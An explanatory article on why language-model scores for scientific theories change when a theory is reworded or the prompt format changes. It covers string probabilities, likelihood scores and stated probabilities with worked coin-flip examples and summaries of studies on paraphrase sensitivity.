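# Sensitivity of language-model hypothesis scores to paraphrase and prompt format

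## What does a language model score when it scores a theory?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers use these probabilities, or numbers the model writes out on request, to score scientific hypotheses and other theories stated in ordinary language. A theory is a claim that people can word in many ways, but the model receives only one particular string of characters. Rewording the theory or changing the prompt's layout usually changes the score, even though the theory is the same.

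A *wording* is one string that states a theory, and a *paraphrase* is another wording with the same intended meaning. The *prompt template* is the fixed text around the theory and the data: labels, separators, order, and instructions.

### The probability of a text

A language model reads from left to right. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

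p(w₁ … w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

The textbook definition in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also multiplies by the probability that the text ends there. Without this factor, the product is the probability that a text *begins* with those words. Because these products are tiny, people work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The sum is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat means that one text is e (about 2.72) times as probable as the other.

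### Bayes' rule for theories

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after data D:

p(T | D) = p(D | T) p(T) / Σ p(D | T′) p(T′)

The prior p(T) is the probability of the theory before the data. The likelihood p(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The posterior is the product of the two, divided by the sum of the same product over all competing theories T′ so that the posteriors add up to one. When data arrive piece by piece, the posterior after each piece becomes the prior for the next. The likelihoods multiply if the observations are independent of one another given the theory, an assumption that *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) states explicitly.

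Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. One theory is that it lands heads 75% of the time, and the only alternative is that it is fair. The first theory gives these flips a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.105. The second gives them 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the biased-coin theory is 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.0625), about 0.63.

Dividing one theory's posterior by another's cancels the sum in the denominator, which helps when nobody can list every rival. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) works with ratios for this reason. After taking logarithms, the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log-likelihood ratio. For two rivals, the log posterior odds are the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), and for the coin they are 0 + ln(0.105 / 0.0625), or 0.52 nats. Potash (2026) explains in *Latent Coherence*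 that a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large on this scale as a rise from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a tenth of a nat is about 2.5 percentage points. A *wording shift*, the change in a score that comes from wording or template alone, adds to the log-odds in the same units as evidence.

### Three scores for one coin

People use three quite different methods to get the numbers for Bayes' rule from a language model. The differences are easy to miss because the results all go by names like "the model's confidence in the hypothesis".

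The *string probability* is the probability of the wording itself. For the coin, the prompt might be:

```
Background: Someone is flipping a coin that may be biased.
Research Question: How often does the coin land on heads?
Hypothesis:
```

The model then scores the continuation "The coin lands on heads 75% of the time." Only the tokens after the last label count toward the score. The prompt doesn't include the flips, so the score can only serve as a prior. The layout comes from *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026), which mixed the real hypothesis from each of 1,323 scientific papers with fifteen wrong ones. Scores computed from token predictions ranked the real one first in 33.0% of cases, pooled over seven open models and two ways of scoring. GPT-5, prompted to rank the candidates, ranked the real one first in 16.6% of cases, and random guessing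 would do so in about 6%. So the text of a hypothesis does carry a usable signal. But each candidate had only one wording, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for the right claim from a preference for its wording. The main score is also an average per token. Averaging keeps long hypotheses from losing on length alone, but the result is no longer the log-probability of the text, which a Bayesian prior would need.

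Some systems use the length of a hypothesis instead of the model's probabilities. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts the tokens in the hypothesis and converts the count into a simplicity score, which serves as a prior. This prior also depends on the wording, since a wordier statement of the same theory gets a lower score.

The *likelihood score* is the probability that the model gives to the data when a wording of the theory is in the prompt:

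```
The coin lands on heads 75% of the time. I flipped the coin four times and it landed on
```

Here the model scores the continuation "heads, heads, tails, heads". It always assigns some probability to other words, so for each flip we divide the probability of the observed outcome by the total probability of "heads" and "tails". *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for single flips, after sentences stating a bias much like the one above.

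The likelihood score may not equal the likelihood. Gupta and colleagues found that base models, those without training to follow instructions, assigned heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better. All the models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters. If a model gives heads 0.7 under both coin theories, the four flips score 0.7³ × 0.3, about 0.103, under each. The ratio is then 1, so the scores favor neither theory. When the model scores the fourth flip, the first three are already in its context, and in the same experiments flips in the context affected the models' predictions more than the stated bias did. The assumption that flips are independent given the theory then fails. Scoring each flip in a fresh prompt restores independence but requires more calls.

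Inaccurate likelihood scores can still be useful for comparing theories, because only the ratios between scores matter. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a system in which theories are small programs that specify how a game works, and advice from other players is part of the evidence. LLaMA-3.1-70B estimates how probable a piece of advice would be if the speaker believed a given theory. The paper concedes that this is a poor model of human speakers, but argues that the posterior depends only on the differences between theories. An error does cancel if it multiplies every theory's score by the same factor, but not if it is specific to one theory's wording.

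The *stated probability* is a number that the model writes when someone asks for it:

```
A coin is one of two kinds, each equally likely. One kind lands on heads 75% of the time. The other is fair. Four flips gave heads, heads, tails, heads. What is the probability that the coin lands on heads 75% of the time? Give your final answer as a single probability between 0 and 1.
```

The last sentence comes from the instructions that Potash gave to seven recent models. The right answer is 0.63. Unlike the other two scores, this one can be any term in Bayes' rule, depending on the question. It is a posterior if the prompt includes the flips and a prior if it doesn't, and a question about the flips *given* the theory yields a likelihood. This score also lets the model reason before it answers, and it doesn't require token probabilities, which companies often withhold for closed models (Rajwal and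 colleagues could not compute their own scores for GPT-5 for that reason). However, the number is generated text, so it need not obey the rules of probability. For example, a model can write 0.63 for one theory and 0.5 for its only rival, even though the two should sum to 1.

### How the scores enter inference

In the coin example, a person wrote down both theories, but research on open-ended theories has to search for them. In two such papers, Bayes' rule assigns probabilities to pieces of text. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) treats the unknown concept as an utterance in natural language, takes the prior from a neural model, and replaces an infinite sum over utterances with a sum over those that a generator proposed. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) also defines a hypothesis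 as a string, and its prior favours short or simple strings.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, took this furthest, by training a language model to produce the posterior samples itself. They write X for a cause or question, Y for an effect or answer, and Z for the missing text that connects them. One of their examples has X as "The cat was hungry", Y as "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and Z as "She ate a mouse". The posterior over Z is

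p(Z | X, Y) = p_LM(XZY) / Σ p_LM(XZ′Y)

where p_LM is the probability that the language model gives to the texts joined end to end. Evaluating p_LM(XZY) for one given Z is easy. Sampling Z is hard, because the model writes from left to right, and choosing the first word of Z correctly would require a sum over every way of finishing Z, each weighted by how well it leads to Y.

Hu and colleagues use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method for learning to sample objects in proportion to a reward. They set the reward to R(Z) = p_LM(XZY) and fine-tune a copy of the language model until the probability that it produces Z is proportional to R(Z). The GFlowNet objective reaches its minimum only when the whole distribution matches, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest reward and tends to settle on a few texts. In a demonstration, they asked a 6-billion-parameter model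 for uniformly random integers between 0 and 100. Fine-tuning reduced the divergence between its output and the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

To apply this to the coin, let X be the background sentence, Z a wording of a theory, and Y the report of the flips. The reward then splits into

log R(Z) = log p_LM(X) + log p_LM(Z | X) + log p_LM(Y | XZ)

The first term is the same for every Z. The second term, the string probability, and the third, the likelihood score, both depend on the exact text of Z, so each wording has its own reward. Better training does not remove these differences, because a perfect sampler would reproduce them exactly.

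In an invented example, the likelihood scores are perfect and the string probabilities are 40, 10 and 60 in a billion.

| Wording | String probability (per billion) | Likelihood score | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin lands on heads 75% of the time. | 40 | 0.105 | 47% |
| Three flips in four come up heads. | 10 | 0.105 | 12% |
| The coin is fair. | 60 | 0.0625 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The first two rows state the same theory in different words, but the sampler counts them as competing theories. When the fair coin is the only alternative, the first wording scores higher than the fair coin and the second scores much lower.

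### Strings and theories

The distinction matters most for proposals that would rest safety on such a posterior. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could block another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. It would hold a Bayesian posterior over theories and average their predictions, so a theory's weight would directly affect the estimate of harm. The prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express a theory "in some chosen language". Bengio and colleagues call the choice of that language "an important question" and leave it open. They name GFlowNets as one way to approximate the posterior, but note that such methods had so far handled only short theories in narrow domains. If the language were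 plain English and the system measured each sentence as worded, a paraphrase ten bits longer would get about a thousandth of the original's prior.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent design, which assigns a true-or-false variable to each statement and uses the statement's text as the variable's name. Two paraphrases are then separate variables that can both be true, whereas in the GFlowNet setting they compete for one unit of probability. The paraphrases should receive equal probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this with paraphrases and translations. The design also calls for training the predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model, so the behaviour of present models is indirect evidence about it.

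String probabilities, by contrast, should not be equal across paraphrases. They should add up. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, make the point with answers to a question about the capital of France. If a model gives 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.4 to "It's Paris", the meaning has probability 0.9. In the same way, a theory is a set of equivalent wordings, and its posterior is the total over the set:

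p(T | D) ∝ Σ p(w) p(D | w), over all wordings w of T

For the coin, this gives the biased theory 58%, the sum of its two rows before rounding. The table's last column is a *posterior over strings*, and merging the rows that mean the same thing turns it into a *posterior over theories*.

The merged figure is still below the 63% that equal priors gave, because the sum replaces those priors with a ratio of 50 to 60, which reflects how likely the model is to write each theory in some form. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the same distinction between predicting which words come next and predicting whether a statement is true. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) describes a string's probability as depending on both the message behind it and how the speaker words that message. Summing over wordings accounts for the choice of words, but the total still depends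 on which messages people tend to express.

Merging also requires deciding which wordings are equivalent. Kuhn and colleagues count two texts as the same if each implies the other in context, and they leave the judgement to a smaller model. Its judgements matched their hand labels on 92.7% and 95.5% of pairs in two sets of short answers. Equivalence is harder to judge for theories, because the same sentence can express different theories on different readings. "Three flips in four come up heads" can describe the coin's tendency or report four flips already made.

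## Why do two wordings of one theory get different scores?

Some differences between wordings are errors and some are not, depending on the kind of score. String probabilities have no reason to match. If a wording w states only one theory T, its probability is the probability that the model expresses T in any form, times the probability of those particular words given that it does:

log p(w) = log p(T) + log p(w | T)

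Here p(T) is the total probability of all wordings of T. In the coin example, the two wordings of the biased-coin theory have string probabilities of 40 and 10 in a billion, so p(T) is 50 in a billion and the shares p(w | T) are 0.8 and 0.2. The wordings' scores differ by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and all of this difference comes from the term log p(w | T). Using p(w) as the theory's prior underestimates its log probability by 0.22 nats with the more common wording and 1.61 nats with the rarer one. The underestimate grows with the number of ways to say the same thing. For a theory with a thousand equally likely wordings, it is 6.9 nats for every wording.

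When someone compares the string probabilities of two theories using one sentence for each, the choice of wording can decide which theory scores higher. The same problem affects comparisons of how well models predict different languages. Researchers commonly use translated sentences for these comparisons, assuming that equal meaning makes them fair. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) tested this assumption in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* with about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions: two human translations and a heavily reworded version of each. They trained small models on parliamentary proceedings and computed the average log-probability per token. With a separate model for each language, the English sentence scored between its German versions in 47% of cases, so the choice of German wording decided which language looked easier to predict.

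Two wordings of one theory should get the same likelihood score, because equivalent theories give the same probability to the same data. The biased-coin theory, for example, gives the four flips a probability of 0.105 however it is worded. Stated probabilities should also match, since two questions that differ only in wording have the same right answer.

Likelihood scores can legitimately differ between wordings in one case. A language model predicts text, and the wording of a theory is a clue to the kind of text it appears in. Coin flips may well be written as "H, H, T, H" after a terse statement from a statistics exercise and as "heads, heads, tails, heads" after a chatty one. Even a perfect predictor of text would then give the spelled-out flips different probabilities after the two statements, while making the same predictions about the coin. Dividing the probability of each observed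 word by the total probability of "heads" and "tails" at that flip removes most of this difference.

What remains depends on how the model represents the prompt. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write the probability of the next token y after a text x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x)

where f(x) is a vector that the network computes from the whole preceding text, g(y) is a fixed vector for each token, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The transformers behind most current language models can be written in this form. If "heads" and "tails" are single tokens, Z(x) cancels and the log-odds of heads against tails are f(x) · (g(heads) − g(tails)). Two wordings therefore agree about the next flip only if their vectors have the same product with g(heads) − g(tails). Next-token training rewards f(x) for predicting what follows each text in the training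 data. It has no term that compares paraphrases with each other, so any agreement between them has to be learned from the data.

### Competition between wordings

The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, so a model that gives more to one wording has less left for the others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect and showed how it distorts multiple-choice tests. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but "bathtub", a much more common answer that isn't listed, takes probability that "whirlpool bath" might have had. In another, the question is which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A.", a less common name for the same country, a lower probability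 than "Canada".

A prior based on string probability favors theories that people can state in only a few ways. Holtzman and colleagues propose correcting for this by dividing the answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question.

This kind of competition largely doesn't affect likelihood scores, because the model scores the same data string under every theory. The flips can also be written in many ways, but if the wording used gets the same share of their total probability under each theory, that share cancels in the ratio. Holtzman and colleagues used this arrangement as a check on a set of cause-and-effect questions, reversing the scoring so that the model scored one fixed premise after each candidate answer. All their scoring methods then performed well.

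Competition does not always change the answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when it can't. Add up the probabilities of all the listed options. Whatever is left over belongs to strings that are not on the list, and in the worst case all of it belongs to synonyms of the runner-up. So the top option is safe if

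1 − (total probability of the listed options) < p(top option) − p(runner-up)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.1 were all on synonyms of "puddle", that concept would reach only 0.45.

Wiegreffe and colleagues could often meet this condition by listing the options in the prompt and adding an example or two. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers on the three datasets tested. Accuracy did not always improve. For OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie, neither of which was instruction-tuned, listing the options raised the options' probability but substantially lowered accuracy, so competition was not the only problem with those models' answers.

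An open-ended search over theories cannot meet the condition. The three sentences in the coin table have a total string probability of 110 in a billion, so the leftover probability is practically 1, about fifty million times the gap of 20 in a billion between the top two. That doesn't prove the ranking wrong, since most of the leftover is on sentences unrelated to either theory. But the sum in the table favors the fair coin by only 60 to 50, and two more wordings of the biased-coin theory at 10 each would reverse it. A missed wording of the fair-coin theory would instead widen its lead. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that one rarely knows all the members of a set of synonyms.

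### Length, rare words and tokens

Most of the term log p(w | T) comes from ordinary features of the sentence, such as its length and vocabulary. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so extra words with a combined probability of 0.1 lower the term by 2.3 nats even if they add nothing to the theory. Rare words lower it more than common ones. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also keep a common word whole but split an unusual synonym into several pieces.

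Averaging per token, as Rajwal and colleagues did, removes the direct penalty on length but makes the score depend on wording in a different way. Suppose a statement of the biased-coin theory has 8 tokens and a log-probability of −24 nats, an average of −3. Someone then adds a stock phrase of four predictable tokens, each with a log-probability of −1 nat. The theory now scores worse on the total, which falls to −28, but better on the average, which rises to −2.33.

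*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured the size of this effect using translations in ten languages and a separate small model for each combination of language and vocabulary size, fifty in all. The rank correlation between average loss per token and number of tokens was −0.93, so texts split into more tokens tended to have lower loss per token. For the total log-probability of a sentence, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. GPT-2, which was trained on English, is an extreme case. Its average loss per token was 2.25 nats for Russian and 3.91 for English, because its tokenizer breaks Russian into many small fragments that are easy to predict one after another. Over whole sentences, its loss was 249 nats for Russian and 99 for English. Paraphrases within one language differ far less, but the same arithmetic applies when one wording uses a technical term and another uses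 plain words.

None of this applies directly to the likelihood score, which covers only the tokens of the data. A long or unusual wording of the theory can affect that score only through the vector f(x).

### Words shared by the theory and the data

Language models tend to repeat words that have already appeared in a text. This is often the right prediction, but it causes errors when the theory and the data share words. "The coin lands on heads 75% of the time" and "The coin lands on tails 25% of the time" state the same theory, if the coin never lands on its edge. But one contains the word "heads" and the other "tails", and the likelihood score measures the probability of those words in the data.

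Suppose a model handles the percentages perfectly, except that mentioning an outcome adds 0.2 nats to that outcome's log-odds. The "heads" wording then gives heads a probability of 0.786, and the "tails" wording gives heads a probability of 0.711. For the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads, both wordings score about 0.104, because 0.75 is the best-fitting probability of heads for these flips and small errors on either side of it barely change the score. For four heads in a row, the scores are 0.381 and 0.255, a gap of 0.40 nats. A check on one data set can therefore miss a wording effect that another data set would reveal.

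The base models that Gupta and colleagues tested favored heads whatever bias the prompt stated. The word "heads" in the prompt could have primed them, or they could have a general preference for "heads" over "tails". Swapping the two words throughout the prompt would help to separate these explanations, because only priming would make the models favor "tails" after the swap.

### Resemblance to training text

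A model may also handle a claim well in the phrasing its training data used and badly in another. Researchers have looked for this with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations. They usually report a probe's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

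Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, applied probes to ten open, non-frontier models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They altered true and false statements from four standard datasets with typos, stray punctuation, negation, Yoda-style inverted word order, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each altered dataset was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, they confirmed that perplexity tracks how often the statements' word sequences occur in those data.

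Haller and colleagues trained the probes afresh on each altered version, so a probe's failure to transfer from normal sentences to odd ones can't be the only explanation for a low score. A low score suggests that the activations no longer separate true from false as cleanly. On the simplest dataset, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B and declined as perplexity rose. The steepest decline came from prompting the model to judge whether the statement is true and comparing the probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false". This method reads no activations and is very close to a hypothesis score. Its slope was −0.64 on the paper's standardized scale, against −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes, where a slope of zero would mean that the alterations made no difference.

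But familiarity is only part of the explanation. Translation barely raised perplexity but reduced the separation more than the other changes did, while negation affected neither perplexity nor one of the probes. Topics with more familiar wording were not consistently more robust. Larger models were not consistently more robust either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the least robust on the nonlinear probe, although larger Llama models did slightly better on the true-or-false question. The changes tested also included typos and Yoda's word order, which are not paraphrases in the usual sense. Haller and colleagues say that natural rewordings would be a better test but are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

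*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested a linear probe on paraphrased questions. The study took five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters and fine-tuned two copies of each, one on correct answers to a set of questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. The probe separated the two copies' activations almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.9997). Zolfaghari then applied it to 106 other questions, reworded in three ways: with synonyms, with a different sentence structure, and by translation into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and every kind of rewording.

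This evidence bears less directly on theories than the study by Haller and colleagues, because the probe distinguishes two fine-tuned copies of a model, and Zolfaghari states that the study does not test whether a model keeps track of the truth. Fine-tuning also leaves traces of its own, since probes could distinguish copies trained on data unrelated to honesty. For four of the five models, the same probe still had an AUC above 0.99 on exam questions from entirely different subjects. It would be strange if a signal survived a change of subject but not a change of synonyms, so something other than the phrasing may have differed in the paraphrase test.

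Neither study measured how much a likelihood score changes. An AUC measures how well a score ranks many statements, so it can stay at 1 even if every individual score changes.

### When the paraphrase states a different theory

Two wordings may also get different scores because they don't state quite the same theory, although the explanations above all assume that they do. *Apples to Apples?* argues that most paraphrases are only near-equivalents that carry different amounts of information, so nobody should expect a model to give them equal probabilities. Its example, from earlier work by Poelman and colleagues, is "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?". Knowing how to play means knowing the rules, but being able to play may also depend on having a board or on whether this is a suitable moment for a game.

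The paper also reports a repeat of the German experiment that used only the two independent translations and left out the heavily reworded versions. By total log-probability, English was now easier to predict than German in every comparison, even when the German set used the more probable translation of each sentence. The ranking was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500. The paper acknowledges that adding the reworded versions back could reverse the result, and that translations also differ somewhat in meaning.

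The decomposition already allows two wordings with the same meaning to have different *string* probabilities, so the objection is a correct but unnecessary defence of that difference. For example, "United States" and "U.S. of A." name the same country but have very different probabilities. Averaging over 500 sentences doesn't help either when the question is about one theory stated in only one sentence.

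The objection matters more for likelihood scores, which ought to be equal for exact equivalents. If a paraphrase changes the theory, the score should change somewhat too. "Three flips in four come up heads" could mean that every group of four flips contains exactly three heads. On that reading, if the tail is equally likely to fall in any of the four positions, the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads has a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.105 for the ordinary biased coin, so the correct score is 0.86 nats higher. The objection therefore explains an observed shift only if the new reading implies a shift of about the same size in the same direction, which has to be checked.

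The quickest way to check whether two wordings state the same theory is to test whether each entails the other, as Kuhn and colleagues did with short answers. "The coin lands on heads 75% of the time" entails "The coin favors heads", but the reverse does not hold, so the two are different theories. One-way entailment is still useful for checking stated probabilities, because the weaker claim must be at least as probable as the stronger one that implies it. However, the judge is usually another language model, which is itself sensitive to wording. Even a judge that is right on 95% of pairs, roughly the accuracy of the one Kuhn and colleagues used, would get ten paraphrases in a row right only about 60% of the time if its errors were independent.

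In human validation, readers can catch differences that an automatic judge misses, such as the missing chessboard. They should see the pairs without the model's scores. It helps to ask them whether any possible observation would support or weaken one claim more than the other.

*Identical predictions on test cases* is the most direct check, because a likelihood is a prediction about data. A person or a program works out what each wording implies for several possible outcomes. The model's own likelihood scores cannot do this job, since they are what is in doubt. For the coin, the results are:

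| Wording | Heads, heads, tails, heads | Four heads | Entailment with the first wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin lands on heads 75% of the time. | 0.105 | 0.316 | – |
| The coin lands on tails 25% of the time. | 0.105 | 0.316 | Both ways |
| Every group of four flips has exactly three heads. | 0.25 | 0 | Implies it, but not the reverse |
| The coin favors heads. | 0.081 | 0.388 | Follows from it, but not the reverse |

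The last row uses an extra assumption, that every probability of heads between 50% and 100% is equally likely, because "favors" does not give an exact probability. Many theories in ordinary language are similarly vague, so two careful people may derive different predictions from the same sentence. Two wordings that agree on a few cases may also disagree on others. But if two wordings pass all three checks and their likelihood scores still differ, the difference is most likely a wording shift.

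### The same problem in people

Human judgments of probability also depend on wording. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a theory in which people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability that A holds rather than B, when exactly one of them does, is

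P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The log-odds are then ln s(A) − ln s(B), so a new description of either hypothesis that changes its support adds a positive or negative term to the log-odds, as a wording shift does.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate the theory with "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". The two descriptions cover exactly the same cases, yet the detailed one generally gets at least as much support:

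s(homicide) ≤ s(by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(by an acquaintance) + s(by a stranger)

This is the *unpacking effect*. Spelling out the components may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, or make those possibilities more salient. Suppose "homicide" and the alternative, an accident, each have a support of 4, so the judged probability of homicide is 0.5. If unpacking homicide raises its support to 5, the probability rises to 0.56, a shift of 0.22 nats in log-odds with no new evidence. Unpacking the alternative would lower the probability of homicide instead.

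Koehler and colleagues told 115 people about college students who each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course each student had taken. The participants judged the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should add up to 1, but for 108 of the 115 they added up to more. The formula explains the excess, since "not economics" covers three majors in one phrase and so gets less support than the three would get if named. The totals were higher for courses that suit all four majors, such as statistics, than for courses that suit none well, such as French literature.

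Under support theory, people's probability judgments for two possibilities, P(A, B) and P(B, A), still add up to one. The probabilities that a language model writes out don't have to. Unpacking a hypothesis can also raise the probability people give it while lowering the probability a language model assigns to it as a string. People tend to judge "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" more probable than "homicide", but the longer phrase is far less probable as a string because it starts with the same word and then needs eight more.

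## How far do scores move when a theory is reworded?

Rewording can change a string probability by many nats and typically changes a stated probability by a few tenths of a nat. No published study seems to have measured how much it changes the likelihood scores of whole theories. Most of the evidence comes from news sentences, exam questions and short reasoning puzzles, so it bears on theories only indirectly.

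### String probabilities

Poelman and de Lhoneux measured how rewording changes a model's loss, though for German news sentences and not for theories. When they sorted the four wordings of each sentence from easiest to hardest, the easiest averaged 5.89 nats per token and the hardest 7.23. The four unsorted versions of the test set differed much less, with average losses between 6.43 and 6.64, because high-loss wordings of some sentences offset low-loss wordings of others. Someone who scores a single theory has only one sentence, so the effect of its wording isn't averaged out.

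A gap of 1.34 nats per token adds up to about 27 nats over a 20-token sentence, if both wordings have that length. This gap is between the highest and lowest scores among four wordings. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, those extremes lie about two standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is about 0.65 nats per token, or 13 nats over the sentence. The heavily reworded versions probably widen the range, and a larger model would have lower losses and perhaps smaller gaps. But even a tenth of this spread would exceed the 0.52 nats of evidence in the four coin flips.

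Variation in scores between wordings need not be an error, but it becomes a problem when someone ranks a theory or an answer by its probability under a single wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), for example, a small model chose the correct answer to a question about electric charge only after "charge of -3" was changed to "negative three charge".

The ranking study by Rajwal and colleagues, the largest test on real scientific hypotheses, used one wording per candidate and one template. They warn that the correct hypotheses, which domain experts wrote, may be more fluent than the wrong ones. A fluent sentence tends to get a higher average probability per token whether or not it is true.

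Memorization is a less likely explanation for the models' success. The benchmark's papers date from 2024 or later, and the best results came from two small Llama models whose training data end in December 2023. But a model can give fluent writing a high score even in a paper it has never seen. When Rajwal and colleagues ranked candidates by average log-probability, all seven open models put the correct hypothesis first for 167 of the 1,323 papers. If the models' successes were independent, their individual success rates would predict fewer than one such paper. The models therefore respond to something in common, which could be scientific plausibility, better writing or unusually weak alternatives.

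The ranking also depended heavily on the scoring formula, even when the wording stayed the same. Rajwal and colleagues tried a score based on *raw logits*, the network's outputs before conversion to probabilities. With this score, Llama 3.2 1B ranked the correct hypothesis first in 53.1% of cases, up from 32.2%, while Gemma 2 2B fell from 35.2% to 13.5%. All seven models now agreed on only 3 papers. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that each model may be picking up different surface cues that happen to favor the correct hypothesis.

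One way to test the fluency explanation is to have the same people rewrite all sixteen candidates several times and count how often the top candidate changes. Rajwal and colleagues report ranks but not the gaps between scores, so their results don't show how large a change in wording would have to be to reverse a ranking.

### Stated probabilities

*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) found that, for statements of the form "If A, then B", the probability of the sentence as text correlated only weakly with the model's direct judgment of the statement. A large shift in string probability therefore doesn't imply a large shift in the number a model writes when asked, so each kind of score needs its own measurement.

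The most recent figures for stated probabilities come from the study by Potash, published in October 2026. It was a response to Scientist AI, the proposed system that would average predictions over possible explanations. Potash tested whether seven current models obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Here X is an event, and z ranges over the possible states of something not given in the prompt, such as a source's reliability.

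In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt lists each source's track record. Given this information, the probability that the plant closes is 0.307. One source, the *Vigoum Gazette*, has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The probability that the plant closes is 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These probabilities are consistent, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

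Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate conversation, so that the model could not adjust one answer to match another. In general, a hidden variable with K states requires 1 + 2K answers. Combining the answers about z with the answers about X given z produces an indirect estimate D of P(X). The *residual* is the gap between the direct and indirect estimates in log-odds:

r = logit P(X) − logit D

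where logit p is the log-odds of p. If a model gave 0.35 for the plant's closure and answered the other four questions correctly, its residual would be 0.20 nats. Potash limited all probabilities to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 so that extreme answers would not dominate.

The other items involved a machine with an unknown fault, a table of battery tests, and claims from the fact-checking dataset HoVer with real names replaced by invented ones. Some prompts stated every relevant number, while others used only words such as "usually", so the model had to supply its own numbers.

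To measure the effect of wording, Potash asked some of the questions in three forms, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". A residual that changes from form to form indicates instability. A residual that stays away from zero in all three indicates that the model's answers are inconsistent with one another however the question is put. Potash separates the two by writing the residual of instance i under wording k as

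rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

where μᵢ is the instance's underlying residual and eᵢₖ is noise with variance σ². The estimate of the noise variance is the average, over the n instances, of the variance across the three wordings:

σ² = (1/n) Σᵢ varₖ(rᵢₖ)

*Rewording noise* is its square root. The *persistent residual* is the typical size of μᵢ. Potash estimates it from the mean r̄ᵢ of each instance's three residuals:

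(persistent residual)² = (1/n) Σᵢ r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3

The mean of three noisy values still contains a third of the noise variance, so the formula subtracts that amount. If the result is negative, the estimate is zero.

Suppose one instance has residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Their variances are 0.04 and 0.09, which average to σ² = 0.065, so the rewording noise σ is 0.25. The means are 0.3 and 0, and their squares average 0.045. Subtracting 0.065/3 leaves 0.023, and its square root, 0.15, is the persistent residual.

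Potash's estimates, in log-odds, rest on 83 instances:

| Model | Rewording noise | Noise when the prompt states every number | Noise when the prompt uses words | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
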